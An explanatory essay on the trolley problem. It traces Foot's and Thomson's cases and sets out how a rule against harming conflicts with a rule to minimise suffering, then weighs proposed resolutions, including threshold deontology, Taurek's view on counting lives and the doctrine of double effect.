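# The trolley problem: when avoiding harm and minimising suffering give opposite answers

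## What are the trolley cases, and which two rules do they bring into conflict?

The trolley problem is a puzzle in moral philosophy about invented cases in which someone can save five people by killing one. In the best-known case, a runaway trolley (tram) is heading for five people, and a passer-by can throw a switch that sends it down a side track, where it will kill one person instead. Most people think the passer-by may throw the switch. In a companion case, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a heavy man off a footbridge into its path, and most people think that would be wrong. Either act would kill one person and save five, so the puzzle is what makes the moral difference, if anything does.

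Philosophers usually use "the trolley problem" to mean a comparison between cases, though people often use the name for the switch case alone, where the question is whether to pull the lever. Lillehammer, in the essay collection *The Trolley Problem*, writes that the problem proper arises only when two cases involve the same harms and most people still judge them differently. Jacobin's *Judith Jarvis Thomson (1929–2020)* (2020), an obituary by someone who had taught the case of a driver turning a trolley, reports that no more than two or three students in any class had ever objected to the turn, and that nobody would think there was a problem if that were the whole story.

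### The driver and the judge

The British philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the runaway tram case in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). She argued that people find abortion hard partly because they do not know what to make of the foetus, and partly because they are confused about what anyone may do when human interests conflict. To examine this second confusion, she set up parallel cases about people who had already been born. She used them to test the doctrine of double effect, a thesis from Catholic moral thought that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect when it would be wrong to cause it as a means or an end.

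One of Foot's pairs begins with a judge facing rioters, who demand a culprit for a crime and threaten bloody revenge on part of the community if they do not get one. Nobody knows who the real culprit is, and the judge can prevent the bloodshed only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Foot compares the judge with a pilot who must decide whether to steer a crashing plane from a more to a less inhabited area. To make the parallel closer, she then replaces the pilot with the driver of a runaway tram, who can only choose between two narrow tracks. Five workmen are on one track and one is on the other, and the tram will kill whoever is on the track he chooses. She also has the rioters hold five hostages, so that the numbers match.

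Foot took it that we would say "without hesitation" that the driver should steer towards the one man, and that most of us would be appalled if the judge framed an innocent man. She wanted to know why we cannot argue from the driver's case to the judge's. She thought the obvious reply, that framing someone corrupts the courts, was too weak, because people are still horrified if a private individual kills an innocent person and passes him off as the criminal. Her own answer, in brief, was that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them.

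The essay also has a pair of medical cases. A doctor is about to give one patient a massive dose of a scarce drug when five others arrive, each of whom needs only a fifth of it. Foot thought we would feel bound to save the five, but that we would not kill a man to make a serum from his body, even if the serum would save several dangerously ill people.

Railway versions of the choice are older than Foot's essay. In 1905 Frank Chapman Sharp put one to undergraduates at the University of Wisconsin in a questionnaire on morals, in which the one person at risk was the switchman's own child. Morandín-Ahuerma (2020), in *Trolleyology*, credits the dilemma to two German jurists, Karl Engisch (1930) and Hans Welzel (1951). Welzel's switchman diverts a goods train that is about to hit a crowded passenger train and kills a group of track workers instead. The question for lawyers is whether he is a criminal.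 Both jurists did write before Foot, but a trolley problem requires a second case to compare with the switchman's.

### The surgeon, the bystander and the man on the footbridge

The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson made Foot's passing example a subject of study in its own right. Thomson (1976) named the problem in *Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem* and called it "a lovely, nasty difficulty". She later explained that Americans call trams trolleys, and that "the trolley problem" sounds better. Mahon (2021) points out in *Murderer At The Switch* that Foot had never directly compared her tram driver with the doctor who needs a body. Thomson did, and she first used the name for the contrast between the two cases.

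Thomson (1985) also made the doctor's case more vivid in *The Trolley Problem*. In her version, called Transplant, a brilliant surgeon has five dying patients. Two need a lung each, two need a kidney each and the fifth needs a heart. A healthy young man with the right blood type comes in for his yearly check-up. The surgeon asks whether he would give up his organs, and he politely declines. Thomson asks whether the surgeon may cut him up anyway.

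Thomson's more important change was to take the choice away from the driver, who runs five people down with his own vehicle if he does not steer away. In her 1976 paper she gave the choice to Frank, a passenger whose driver has just died of shock. In 1985, in the case called Bystander, she gave it to a passer-by who finds himself next to a switch after the driver has fainted. The bystander kills one person if he throws the switch, whereas if he does nothing he lets five people die but kills nobody.

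Footbridge also dates from 1976. George is standing on a bridge over the track and knows enough about trolleys to see that the approaching one is out of control. Only a very heavy weight in its path will stop it, and the only one available is a fat man watching from the same bridge. Modern versions often give the man a heavy backpack instead. Edmonds (2025) does this in *Thought experiment 10* out of deference to present-day sensibilities.

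By 1985 Thomson was using the name "trolley problem" for the contrast between Bystander and Transplant. She later said she regretted having confused matters by giving one name to two problems, though she did not think it had done much damage. Many later writers, including Edmonds, introduce the problem with Bystander and Footbridge.

### The two rules

The cases set two familiar moral rules against each other.

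- The harm-avoidance rule: Do not act in a way that kills or injures an innocent person who has not agreed to it.
- The minimising rule: Choose the option that leaves the least suffering.

The harm-avoidance rule only forbids actions. Someone who stands by while a trolley kills five people has not broken it, though we may still criticise him. It also does not protect a man who freely offers his life for the five, so it matters that the young man in Transplant refuses. The minimising rule gives an answer whenever the options differ in total suffering, and under it a death one causes counts the same as a death one could have prevented.

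Both rules are disputed, and the minimising rule has had critics even in cases where nobody has to kill anyone. Elizabeth Anscombe, whose reply the *Oxford Review* printed directly after Foot's essay, saw nothing wrong with giving the whole dose of the scarce drug to the one patient. She argued that the drug went to somebody who needed it, so none of the five could say that the doctor had wronged him. She agreed that saving more people is a good reason for a choice, but denied that a person who acts for some other reason must be acting badly.

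In the trolley cases, the number of deaths serves as the measure of suffering. Applied in full, the minimising rule would also count the pain of dying and the grief of the families, but if each death causes the same amount of misery and loss, five deaths are worse than one. In a study of moral choice, Bartels (2008) makes the corresponding point that utilitarianism, the theory that we should add up everyone's welfare and count each person equally, amounts in choices of this kind to counting the lives each option saves. But if the one man had six small children and the five had no family at all, a count of deaths could be a poor guide to the suffering.

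So the stories depend on several stipulations. One is that everyone knows what will happen. Foot admitted that real life is seldom like this, since the man on the narrow track might find a foothold on the side of the tunnel and cling on. Thomson gives her track steep banks so that nobody can scramble clear. Another stipulation is that there is no other option. The brakes have failed, the patients will die today without the organs, and nothing else on the bridge is heavy enough, so George cannot stop the trolley by jumping himself. It is hard to close off every alternative. Elizabeth Brassfield, a former student of Mahon's, noticed that if the young man's organs suit all five patients, then the patients must suit one another, so the story also has to rule out cutting up one of the dying to save the other four.

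Finally, all six people are strangers to the agent, and none of them has a special claim to be spared. (Sharp's switchman, by contrast, had his own child on the line.) Thomson showed that changing this condition can change the answer. In one version, the five are gangsters dressed as workmen who have tied the one real workman to the side track, hoping that somebody will turn the trolley onto him. It would then be better to let it hit the five. In 1976 she imagined that the one was a convalescent having lunch on the side track at the mayor's invitation, while the five were employees who had been warned of the danger and received higher pay because of it. She thought it wrong to turn the trolley on him. But if the one was a schoolboy who had climbed the fence and ignored the warning signs, she thought the trolley must be turned on him to save five regular workmen.

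### The five cases side by side

An act is permissible if doing it is not wrong, required if not doing it is wrong, and forbidden if doing it is wrong.

| Case | If the agent acts | If the agent does not | Harm-avoidance rule | Minimising rule | What most people say |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | He steers onto the other track and kills one | He drives into the five and kills them | No verdict: he kills either way | Steering is required | Steering is permissible; some say required |
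| Judge | He has one innocent man executed | The rioters kill five hostages | Framing is forbidden | Framing is required | Framing is forbidden |
| Bystander | He turns the trolley and kills one | The trolley kills five | Turning is forbidden | Turning is required | Turning is permissible; fewer say required |
| Footbridge | He pushes the man and kills him | The trolley kills five | Pushing is forbidden | Pushing is required | Pushing is forbidden |
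| Transplant | The surgeon kills the visitor for his organs | Five patients die of organ failure | Operating is forbidden | Operating is required | Operating is forbidden |

The last column was originally based on informal reports. Foot wrote of what "most of us" would feel, and Thomson of "everybody" to whom she had put a case, which was not a random sample. Psychologists have since asked larger numbers of people, and the main contrast has held up. *Order effects in moral judgment* (Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel, 2012) describes it as a puzzling finding that people tend to agree with redirecting the trolley but not with pushing the man.

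Driver differs from the other cases in the table because the harm-avoidance rule cannot decide it. The driver kills innocent people whichever way he steers, so the minimising rule can decide the case alone. Thomson recognised a possible objection, that a driver who freezes at the controls does not act at all. She wrote that his driving the trolley into the five would consist in "just sitting there, doing nothing". She still thought it right to say that he kills them, but conceded that it is not easy to explain why.

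In Bystander, the minimising rule requires throwing the switch, but the harm-avoidance rule forbids it because the man on the side track is innocent and has not agreed to die. As Thomson put it, he did not volunteer his life, and the bystander volunteers it for him. Most people think the bystander may turn the trolley but doesn't have to. Thomson held this view in 1985, but eventually decided that he may not turn it.

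Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of an act depends only on how good its outcome is compared with the alternatives; utilitarianism is its best-known form. Lillehammer notes that strict consequentialists see no basic moral difference between the cases and think we should minimise the harm in each, all else being equal. Their opponents object to exactly this. Mahon traces Foot's judge to the Australian philosopher H. J. McCloskey, who in 1957 attacked a version of utilitarianism with the story of a sheriff who could prevent anti-Black riots by framing a Black man he knew to be innocent. Foot kept the structure of the story but dropped its racial setting.

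Deontology is the family of views on which some acts are wrong even when they would bring about the best outcome. The harm-avoidance rule is deontological, and anyone who held it without exceptions would leave the switch alone. Most deontologists who write about trolleys want to allow the switch and forbid the push, so they need a more complicated rule and a reason to believe it. Kamm (2024) compares the questions that arise here to a detective's questions about who did the killing and how. Driver and Bystander differ in who turns the trolley, while Bystander and Footbridge differ in how the one man comes to be in its way.

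A strict follower of either rule would treat Bystander, Footbridge and Transplant alike, because in each case the agent either kills one innocent person who has not agreed to die or lets five others die. Yet most people follow the minimising rule in Bystander and the harm-avoidance rule in Footbridge and Transplant.

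## How can two sensible rules contradict each other, and what follows when they do?

The two rules conflict in Bystander, but this is not yet a logical contradiction. The negation of "the bystander ought to turn the trolley" is "it is not true that he ought to turn it", which is weaker than "he ought not to turn it". Similarly, someone who has promised to be in two places at noon has two duties and can fulfil only one, but we can describe his situation without contradiction.

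To derive a contradiction, we have to add two principles that philosophers often take for granted. The first, agglomeration, is that a person who ought to do each of two things ought to do both. The second is that "ought" implies "can", so nobody has a duty to do what is impossible for him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* lays out an argument that applies to Bystander as follows.

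1. The bystander ought to turn the trolley (minimising rule).
2. The bystander ought to leave the trolley alone (harm-avoidance rule).
3. Someone who ought to do each of two things ought to do both (agglomeration).
4. So the bystander ought to turn the trolley and leave it alone (from 1, 2 and 3).
5. Nobody has a duty to do what he cannot do ("ought" implies "can").
6. The bystander cannot both turn the trolley and leave it alone.
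7. So it is not true that he ought to do both (from 5 and 6).

Lines 4 and 7 contradict each other. Line 6 is beyond dispute, so at least one of lines 1, 2, 3 and 5 must be false.

The contradiction also follows without lines 3 and 5. Most philosophers accept that no act is both required and forbidden, because whatever is required is permissible and whatever is permissible is not forbidden. Lines 1 and 2 are about the same act, so together they violate this principle.

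Whether two rules conflict depends on the facts of the case as well as on the rules. In 1980 the American logician Ruth Barcan Marcus proposed calling a set of rules consistent if there is some possible world where everyone can always obey all of them. The two trolley rules are consistent by this definition, since there could be a world in which nobody ever has to kill one person to save five. But that does not help a bystander who faces that choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the position of a defence lawyer who must keep her client's secrets and must also tell the court if he commits perjury. If he does, she cannot obey both rules, even though there could be a world in which clients never lie.

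### Why the clash is easy to miss

Someone could follow both rules for a lifetime and never have to choose between them, because in ordinary life almost every way of injuring people adds to the total amount of suffering. Punching a stranger, selling poisoned food and driving drunk break both rules. Surgeons cut people open for their own good, but their patients agree to it, so the rule against harming people does not apply.

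A person who thinks he has found an exception to the rule against killing is often wrong. He may overestimate the danger or overlook a harmless way out, and he may have something to gain from the killing. So even someone who cared only about minimising suffering would have good reason to distrust the thought "I must kill this man to save the others", although the trolley stories stipulate that it is true.

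Real clashes also happen on a larger scale. A government that builds a motorway knows that some people will die on it. The conflict attracts little attention because the government does not know who they will be, and few people would call the road builders killers.

### Dropping a rule, ranking the rules, adding exceptions

The simplest remedy is to give up one of the rules. Without the harm-avoidance rule, the surgeon in Transplant has to operate. Foot also described a worry that a murderer known to keep his promises could make it our duty to kill an innocent citizen by threatening to kill two others if we refused. Without the minimising rule, the bystander has to leave the switch alone. We would also lose the only rule that decides Driver, and the obvious reason to divide a scarce drug among five patients rather than give it all to one.

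Someone who wants to keep both rules could rank them. If the harm-avoidance rule always comes first, the surgeon may not operate, and the driver, who will kill someone whatever he does, can follow the minimising rule. But the bystander may not turn the trolley, even to save five thousand people on the main track. If the minimising rule always comes first, the harm-avoidance rule only breaks ties.

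Fixed rankings are implausible elsewhere in morality too. Preventing harm usually matters more than keeping a promise, but a very important promise can outweigh a slight harm. A ranking also cannot help when a rule conflicts with itself. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi camp tells a mother to choose which of her two children will die, and says he will have both killed if she refuses. She has the same reason to save each child. Philosophers who think she must have an option that isn't wrong usually say that she is only required to save one or the other.

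Another option is to write exceptions into the rules. The American philosopher Alan Donagan held that moral rules have no exceptions once we have stated all their tacit conditions. The harm-avoidance rule would then read "Do not kill an innocent person who has not agreed to it, unless...", and it is hard to say what should follow "unless". An exception for people standing next to a switch would fit the verdicts, but it gives no reason why switches should matter. The doctrine of double effect is one serious attempt to complete the rule.

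### Weighing the rules

In *The Right and the Good* (1930), the British philosopher W. D. Ross suggested that rules like these state considerations that can outweigh one another, which he called prima facie duties. Breaking a promise always counts against an act and helping someone always counts in its favour, but what a person ought to do depends on the balance. This removes the contradiction, because lines 1 and 2 now describe what the bystander has some reason to do, and a person can have reasons both for and against the same act. An outweighed duty still has some force. If I break a trivial promise to help someone in need, I should make it up to the person I let down.

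Ross thought the duty not to injure was generally more binding than the duty to help, and that we would not normally think it right to kill one person to keep another alive. That leaves open whether it is right to kill one person to save five. A natural suggestion is that killing is worse than letting die by some fixed amount, and we can test this with the trolley cases.

Suppose that killing one person is as bad as letting *w* people die. If the bystander turns the trolley, he kills one person, and if he doesn't, he lets five die. So turning is permissible only if *w* is at most 5. The surgeon faces the same choice between killing one person and letting five die, but most people think he may not operate, which would require *w* to be more than 5.

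| Case | Cost of acting | Cost of not acting | What most people say about acting | What *w* must be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | *w* | 5*w* | Permissible | Anything above 0 |
| Bystander | *w* | 5 | Permissible | 5 or less |
| Footbridge | *w* | 5 | Forbidden | More than 5 |
| Transplant | *w* | 5 | Forbidden | More than 5 |

No single weight fits the last three rows. Any *w* above 5 fits Foot's own cases, since it forbids the surgeon to operate but still lets the driver steer towards the one man. Thomson found this solution attractive, in the form "Killing one is worse than letting five die", but showed that it fails once a bystander takes the driver's place, because it would forbid him to throw the switch.

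No single *w* fits someone who would turn the trolley to save two people but would not cut up the visitor to save twenty, because the first choice requires a *w* of no more than 2 and the second requires one of more than 20. The calculation is also hard to reconcile with the common view that the bystander may turn the trolley but doesn't have to. If he should always take the less bad option, he has a free choice only when *w* is exactly 5.

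A defender of weights could explain the verdict in Transplant by counting its wider harms, but only if people find out what the surgeon did. If people heard that surgeons sometimes cut up visitors, they would stay away from hospitals, and many would die for lack of treatment. Suppose this adds 3 to the harm of operating, and that *w* is also 3. Then the harm of operating is 6 and the harm of turning the trolley is 3, which fits both verdicts. But most people still think the surgeon may not operate even if we stipulate that nobody will ever find out. The explanation also doesn't apply to Footbridge, which doesn't involve a hospital.

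One could also deny that a killing has the same weight wherever it occurs. The American philosopher Shelly Kagan argued in 1988 that many arguments from paired cases depend on this assumption, which he called the additive fallacy. Ross would have rejected it too, since he thought there were no general rules for comparing the strength of duties. They may well be right. But anyone who accepts both verdicts still has to explain what makes killing weigh more in Transplant than in Bystander, and it can't be the number of people who die.

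Many deontologists think we may not kill one person to save five but may do so to save a city. On this view, called threshold deontology, the harm-avoidance rule gives way once enough lives are at stake. The threshold would have to be five or fewer to permit turning the trolley in Bystander, but above five to forbid killing someone for their organs in Transplant. A threshold may make deontology less alarming in a catastrophe, but it cannot explain why people judge these two cases differently when the numbers are the same.

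It is also hard to say where the threshold should be. If it is a thousand lives, we must let 999 people die rather than kill one person, but we may kill that person if one more life is in danger. The American legal philosopher Larry Alexander raised objections of this kind in 2000. Michael Moore, who defends thresholds, compares them to the number of stones that make a heap, since heaps exist even though nobody can say exactly what that number is.

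### Wrong whatever he does

All these remedies assume that the bystander can do something that isn't wrong. The British philosopher Bernard Williams thought that a person might have no such option. In a 1965 essay he discussed Agamemnon, who in Greek tragedy must sacrifice his daughter so that his fleet can sail to Troy. Williams described the king as having a duty to further the expedition and a duty not to kill her, and being unable to fulfil both. We could likewise say that the bystander ought to save the five and ought not to kill the one. Williams avoided concluding that anyone ought to do the impossible by rejecting agglomeration, the principle that if we ought to do each of two things, we ought to do both. Others have kept agglomeration and denied that "ought" implies "can".

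This does not block every argument for a contradiction. The bystander can save the five only by killing the one. If we ought to do anything we cannot avoid doing when we fulfil a duty, then he ought to kill the one, and the same act is again both required and forbidden. Believers in genuine dilemmas therefore usually reject this principle as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the fair demand that they give a reason other than the dilemmas themselves.

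Williams and Marcus both appealed to how people feel after such a choice. A bystander who has turned the trolley might feel guilty when he meets the dead man's family, and we might think less of him if he didn't. He might feel just as guilty about the five if he had left the switch alone. If his guilt would be appropriate in both cases, and guilt is appropriate only when someone has done wrong, then he does wrong either way.

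But regret may be appropriate when guilt is not. An army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic will feel terrible about the pain she causes, though she has done nothing wrong. Insisting that the bystander should feel guilt and not just regret assumes that he did wrong, which is what the argument was meant to prove. People can also understandably feel guilty when they are not at fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a careful driver who kills a seven-year-old boy when the boy's sled shoots out under the car. We would find it strange if the driver felt no guilt, even though he could not have seen the boy coming.

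I think there is a more basic problem with treating the trolley cases as genuine dilemmas.

 

Most people think the surgeon does nothing wrong when he sends the young man home, although the two rules conflict there just as they do in Bystander. A conflict between the rules is therefore not enough to make wrongdoing inevitable, and a believer in dilemmas still has to explain how the two cases differ. Either way, Marcus's practical advice holds up. She thought we should arrange our lives and institutions so that such conflicts seldom arise, as a tram company does when it maintains its brakes.

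### Is one of the rules only a rule of thumb?

The contradiction also disappears if one of the rules is a heuristic, which usually gives the right answer but can fail in unusual cases. Utilitarians have long said that the rules of ordinary morality are heuristics. The British philosopher R. M. Hare worked the idea out most fully in *Moral Thinking* (1981), where he distinguished two levels of moral thought. At the intuitive level, people follow simple learned principles, such as "do not kill", and feel guilty if they break them. At the critical level, they ask which principles it would be best for people to have, and what to do when principles conflict. Hare thought they should answer by giving equal weight to everyone's preferences, as a utilitarian would.

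Hare imagined an archangel with unlimited knowledge and no bias, who would need only the critical level. Human beings are short of time and information and good at deceiving themselves, so they usually do better to stick to their principles. Hare applied this to a version of the organ case, in which a down-and-out wanders into a hospital and his heart and kidneys would save two patients. He thought real doctors could hardly ever be sure enough of the consequences to justify killing the man, and that it is best if they are firmly set against it. So we should expect good people to be horrified by Transplant, even if utilitarianism is true. On this view, however, if we hold all the stipulations fixed, the surgeon ought to operate.

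The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has a more modest theory that he does not base on utilitarianism. He argues that people use moral heuristics much as they use mental shortcuts to estimate probabilities, and that they make mistakes when they apply them outside their usual setting. One of his examples comes from an experiment by Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff. Participants chose between a car in which drivers had a 2% chance of dying in a serious crash and one in which the chance was 1%, plus a 0.01% chance that the airbag would kill them. More than two-thirds chose the more dangerous car. Sunstein argues that they were applying a sensible rule against rewarding betrayals of trust to a device that cannot betray anyone.

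Sunstein explains the trolley verdicts in the same way. He thinks it is good that people find it abhorrent to throw someone to his death, but he sees no difference in principle between Footbridge and Bystander. In his view, philosophers who look for one are trying to justify an intuition that goes wrong in this case. He later asked in *Is Deontology a Heuristic?* whether the same might be true of deontology as a whole.

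Sunstein's critics doubt that we can identify the errors so easily. Koehler and Gershoff thought that their own participants had not necessarily made a mistake, because an airbag that kills people also destroys trust in carmakers and safety agencies. Sunstein replied that people lose this trust only because they are already averse to betrayal. John Mikhail, who studies moral cognition, defended the use of strange cases because psychologists often use artificial stimuli to find out how the mind works. He thought that the trolley verdicts came from a structured capacity for moral judgment. Such a capacity would explain the verdicts without showing that they are correct.

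The legal scholar Barbara Fried raised a problem that matters more here. We can check the answer a factual shortcut gives because we know what the person is trying to find out, but to judge a moral rule we first have to know whether it serves some further aim or is a principle in its own right.

The contradiction does not show which rule is fundamental and which is a shortcut. If what ultimately matters is to leave as little suffering as possible, the harm-avoidance rule is a good shortcut, because injuring people usually increases suffering, but it fails in Bystander and Transplant. If what ultimately matters is to respect each person's claim not to be killed, the minimising rule is the shortcut. It works well when we can help people without violating anyone's claims, but it fails in Transplant. Either view explains why the rules agree in daily life. Sunstein acknowledged that opponents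 of utilitarianism could likewise call it a heuristic.

Peter Singer, a utilitarian, thought that Sunstein's work favoured his side, because deontologists rely so heavily on intuitions about cases. He suggested that we work out our underlying values and then see which intuitions merely serve them. But a deontologist may do this and find that not killing people is one of his underlying values. To show that the harm-avoidance rule is the heuristic, a utilitarian needs a separate argument, either for utilitarianism or against the reliability of the intuitions behind the rule. Psychologists have looked for evidence that these intuitions are unreliable.

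### Should we count lives at all?

The argument so far has assumed that five deaths are worse than one. Elizabeth Anscombe saw nothing wrong with giving all of a scarce drug to one patient instead of sharing it among five. She thought every patient who needed the drug could complain if the doctor let it go to waste, but she denied that belonging to a group of five gave anyone a stronger claim to it.

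The American philosopher John Taurek went further in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). In his version of the drug case, he would toss a coin, so that each of the six had an equal chance of survival. He argued that the five deaths would be worse for each of the five, and the one man's death would be worse for him, but nobody would suffer all five losses. He said the same about pain: "Suffering is not additive in this way." Slight headaches in many people do not add up to a migraine for anyone. If Taurek was right, the minimising rule is wrong to add up the suffering of different people, and line 1 of the contradiction loses its support.

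Taurek also argued from what people may do for themselves. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, reconstructed this argument with a case in which we can save either one stranger's life or another stranger's arm. The owner of the arm would be allowed to save it rather than the other person's life. If what we ought to do must be the same as what he ought to do, then it can't be true that we ought to save the life. Parfit replied that we and the owner are in different positions. Morality may allow the owner to give special weight to his own loss, but we would lose nothing by saving the life. Because the case has only one person on each side, Taurek's argument, if it worked, would undermine our duty to prevent the greater harm even when the numbers are equal.

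Parfit also denied that a coin toss is the only way to treat people equally. Someone who saves the five can give each person's life the same weight, and five count for more than one because each of them counts. With a fair coin, everyone has a 50% chance, and on average three people survive. If we save the larger group, five survive, but the one has no chance. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* contains a compromise. When the groups are almost the same size, say a million people and a million and one, it may be right to toss a coin, because giving everyone a chance is worth more than one extra life. On this view, numbers are one of the things that matter.

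Other replies try to show that Taurek's position is unstable. Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon have argued that if one person is in danger on each side, their claims balance, so when four more people join one side, their claims ought to break the tie. Otherwise their presence would make no difference. A follower of Taurek can answer that an extra consideration doesn't always break a tie. *Don't Count on Taurek* objects that people who ignored numbers would make inconsistent choices. Sanders (1988), in *Why the numbers should sometimes count*, takes up Taurek's distinction between losses to people, which do not add up, and losses of people, which Taurek thought we must not consider because people are not objects. Sanders argues that the numbers are always relevant, though only sometimes decisive.

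Parfit's reply seems enough to justify saving the five when nobody has to be killed. But a reader who sides with Taurek still faces the trolley problem. Thomson thought Taurek might want the driver to toss a coin rather than simply turn the trolley. She doubted that anyone would say the same of the surgeon, so Taurek would have to explain why a driver may toss a coin to decide whether to kill one man, but a surgeon may not.

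## What does the doctrine of double effect say about the trolley cases?

The doctrine of double effect offers a general exception to the harm-avoidance rule, which depends on whether the agent intends the harm or merely foresees it. Foot begins by comparing two public policies. Most of us think a government may raise the level of education even if statistics predict more suicides as a result, but not that it may kill people with mental disabilities to help cancer research.

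### Intending and foreseeing

In the strict sense, a person intends both his ends and the means he chooses to reach them, even if he regrets the means. For example, if we lock up dangerous people for everyone's safety, we intend to confine them, though we would rather not have to. A side effect is something a person expects his act to cause but which is neither his end nor his means.

People still bring about side effects voluntarily. Stuchlik (2024), in *Elizabeth Anscombe on Murder*, explains Anscombe's view with the example of someone who takes a medicine knowing that it will give him a stomach ache. He gives himself the stomach ache voluntarily, since he could have avoided it by not taking the medicine. But if we ask why he is giving himself a stomach ache, he can only tell us what the medicine is for, because he has no reason to want the stomach ache itself.

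Foot suggests a way to tell the two apart, which is to ask what the agent would do if the harm failed to happen. If the man on the narrow track finds a foothold and the tram rushes past him, the driver will be glad. He does not jump down and "brain him with a crowbar". But if the innocent man survives the hanging, the judge has to find another way to kill him, because only a death will satisfy the mob. The bystander at the switch is like the driver, since the five are safe even if the one man leaps clear. If the fat man misses the track, however, George's plan has failed. (George might be glad if the man stopped the trolley and somehow lived, and critics of the doctrine have made a good deal of this.)

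Foot did not think her test showed that intention matters in itself. The judge makes a death certain, while a real driver makes it only very likely, and someone who cared only about minimising suffering would also take account of that difference. To test the doctrine fairly, we have to make the deaths equally certain, as the trolley stories do. In 1967 Foot concluded that intention played only a minor part in our verdicts, but she later changed her mind. *Anscombe, Thomson, and Double Effect* (Cavanaugh, 2016) quotes a 1985 note in which she says she was wrong to have called the distinction irrelevant to moral judgement.

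### From self-defence to four conditions

The doctrine is usually traced to *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense?*, an article in the *Summa Theologica* of the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas. Augustine had seemed to forbid private citizens to kill even to save their own lives. Aquinas answered that one act can have two effects, only one of which the agent intends. A man who fights off an attacker intends to save himself, and the attacker's death is "beside the intention". His defence becomes unlawful if he uses more force than he needs. Aquinas allowed soldiers and officers of the law to intend to kill, as long as they acted for the public good and not out of private hatred.

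Scholars disagree about whether this is the modern doctrine. In 1937 the Jesuit Vicente Alonso argued that Aquinas only forbade people to want an attacker's death for its own sake, and would have let them choose it as a means of survival. Mangan, in *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect* (1949), replied by pointing to the passage about soldiers. There Aquinas allowed soldiers to intend to kill, but only for the common good, which makes the death a means rather than an end in itself. So when he told private citizens not to intend an attacker's death, he probably ruled it out as a means too.

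Cardinal Cajetan made the point explicit in the early sixteenth century. A doctor who prescribes a potion intends both the potion and the cure, but not the weakness the potion causes. Over the next hundred years theologians applied the idea to other problems, including the deaths of innocent people in war. In 1647 Domingo de Santa Teresa, writing about when one may permit illicit sexual pleasure, gave an account general enough to apply to all of morality. Mangan credits Jean-Pierre Gury's 1850 textbook with the first complete modern treatment. Kaczor (1998) argues in *Double-Effect Reasoning* that the doctrine's character changed between Aquinas and such textbooks. The USCCB's *Catechism of the Catholic Church* (the US bishops' edition of the Church's official summary of doctrine) still uses Aquinas's account of self-defence, and adds that self-defence is not an exception to the ban on murdering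 the innocent.

In Mangan's formulation, a person may do something that he foresees will have both a good and a bad effect if he meets four conditions.

1. The act is good in itself, or at least neutral.
2. He intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means to the good effect.
4. He has a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect.

In *What Have I Done?*, Chappell finds almost the same wording in later Catholic philosophers, but does not know whether any version is authoritative for Catholics.

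The first condition excludes acts that are wrong whatever their consequences, such as perjury on the traditional view. To apply it, we have to describe the act without the harm we are trying to assess, or every harmful act would fail the condition. James Murphy argues in *The Principle of Double Effect* (2013) that "the act itself" should mean the type of act.

Mangan took the second condition to concern the agent's ultimate end. A bystander who throws the switch because he hates the man on the side track does not meet it, even though he saves five people. The third condition concerns means, and Gury's reason for it was that we may never do evil, however slight, so that good may come of it. He concluded that nobody may lie, even to save a life.

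The fourth condition involves more than counting lives. According to Domingo, the reason for acting must be weightier when the harm is greater, more certain or more closely connected to the act, and when there are fewer ways to prevent it once the act is under way. Mangan warned that the doctrine is not a mathematical formula, and that moralists often reach opposite conclusions about the same case.

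In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the American political theorist Michael Walzer added that the agent must try to reduce the side effect, even if that means accepting some personal risk or giving up part of the benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* endorses his argument. The trolley cases give the bystander no way to reduce the side effect. If there were a third, empty track, he would have to use it, and if he had time to run and warn the man on the side track, he would have to do that, even at some danger to himself.

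### Applying the conditions

In Bystander, throwing a railway switch is a neutral act, and the bystander wants to save the five. The one man's death does nothing to help them, because they are out of danger as soon as the trolley leaves their track. Saving five lives seems a serious enough reason to accept one death. So the bystander may turn the trolley, and the driver may steer away from the five for the same reasons. Mangan's conditions set out when a person may act, not when he must, which fits the common verdict.

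George also wants to save five people, and doing so would kill one. But in Footbridge the trolley stops only because it hits the man, so pushing him violates the third condition. It arguably violates the first as well, since shoving an unwilling man off a bridge is assault, whatever the consequences.

The surgeon in Transplant also has a good end, and removing organs is acceptable when their owner agrees, but the visitor has refused. Even if we ignored his refusal, the patients would recover only because the surgeon had cut him up, so the operation violates the third condition. Saving more patients would not make it permissible on Mangan's version, because an act has to meet all four conditions.

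In Judge, the rioters go home because they think the culprit is dead, so the innocent man's death is again the means. Framing him also violates the first condition, if knowingly condemning an innocent man is unjust in itself. Cajetan defended a different judge, who privately knows that the accused is innocent but must sentence him on the evidence given in court. Cajetan thought this judge kills only incidentally, by doing what his office requires. Foot's judge cannot use this defence, because he frames the man to have someone to execute.

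The judge knows that if he refuses, the rioters will kill five hostages, but only the rioters intend those deaths. Foot saw this as part of the doctrine's appeal, since it answers the worry about murderers who make threats.

*The Ethical Relevance of the Intended/Foreseen Distinction According to Anscombe* (Cavanaugh, 2015) applies Anscombe's view to a story by Bernard Williams. A captain is about to have twenty captives shot, but offers to release nineteen if a traveller named Jim will shoot the other one. Anscombe would tell Jim to refuse, and would deny that refusing made him a murderer. If we were as responsible for the deaths we foresee as for the deaths we intend, refusing to murder one person could count as murdering others, and nobody in Jim's position could obey an absolute ban on murder.

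### How the doctrine would reconcile the two rules

For Kamm, the challenge is to say what form a constraint on harming takes if it allows us to turn the trolley. A follower of double effect can answer by narrowing the harm-avoidance rule so that it forbids killing or injuring an innocent person who has not agreed to it, as an end or as a means. The minimising rule then governs side effects. In Bystander, the narrower rule does not forbid turning the trolley, so it no longer conflicts with the minimising rule. In Footbridge and Transplant, it forbids the killing, and the minimising rule does not apply because the death is not a side effect.

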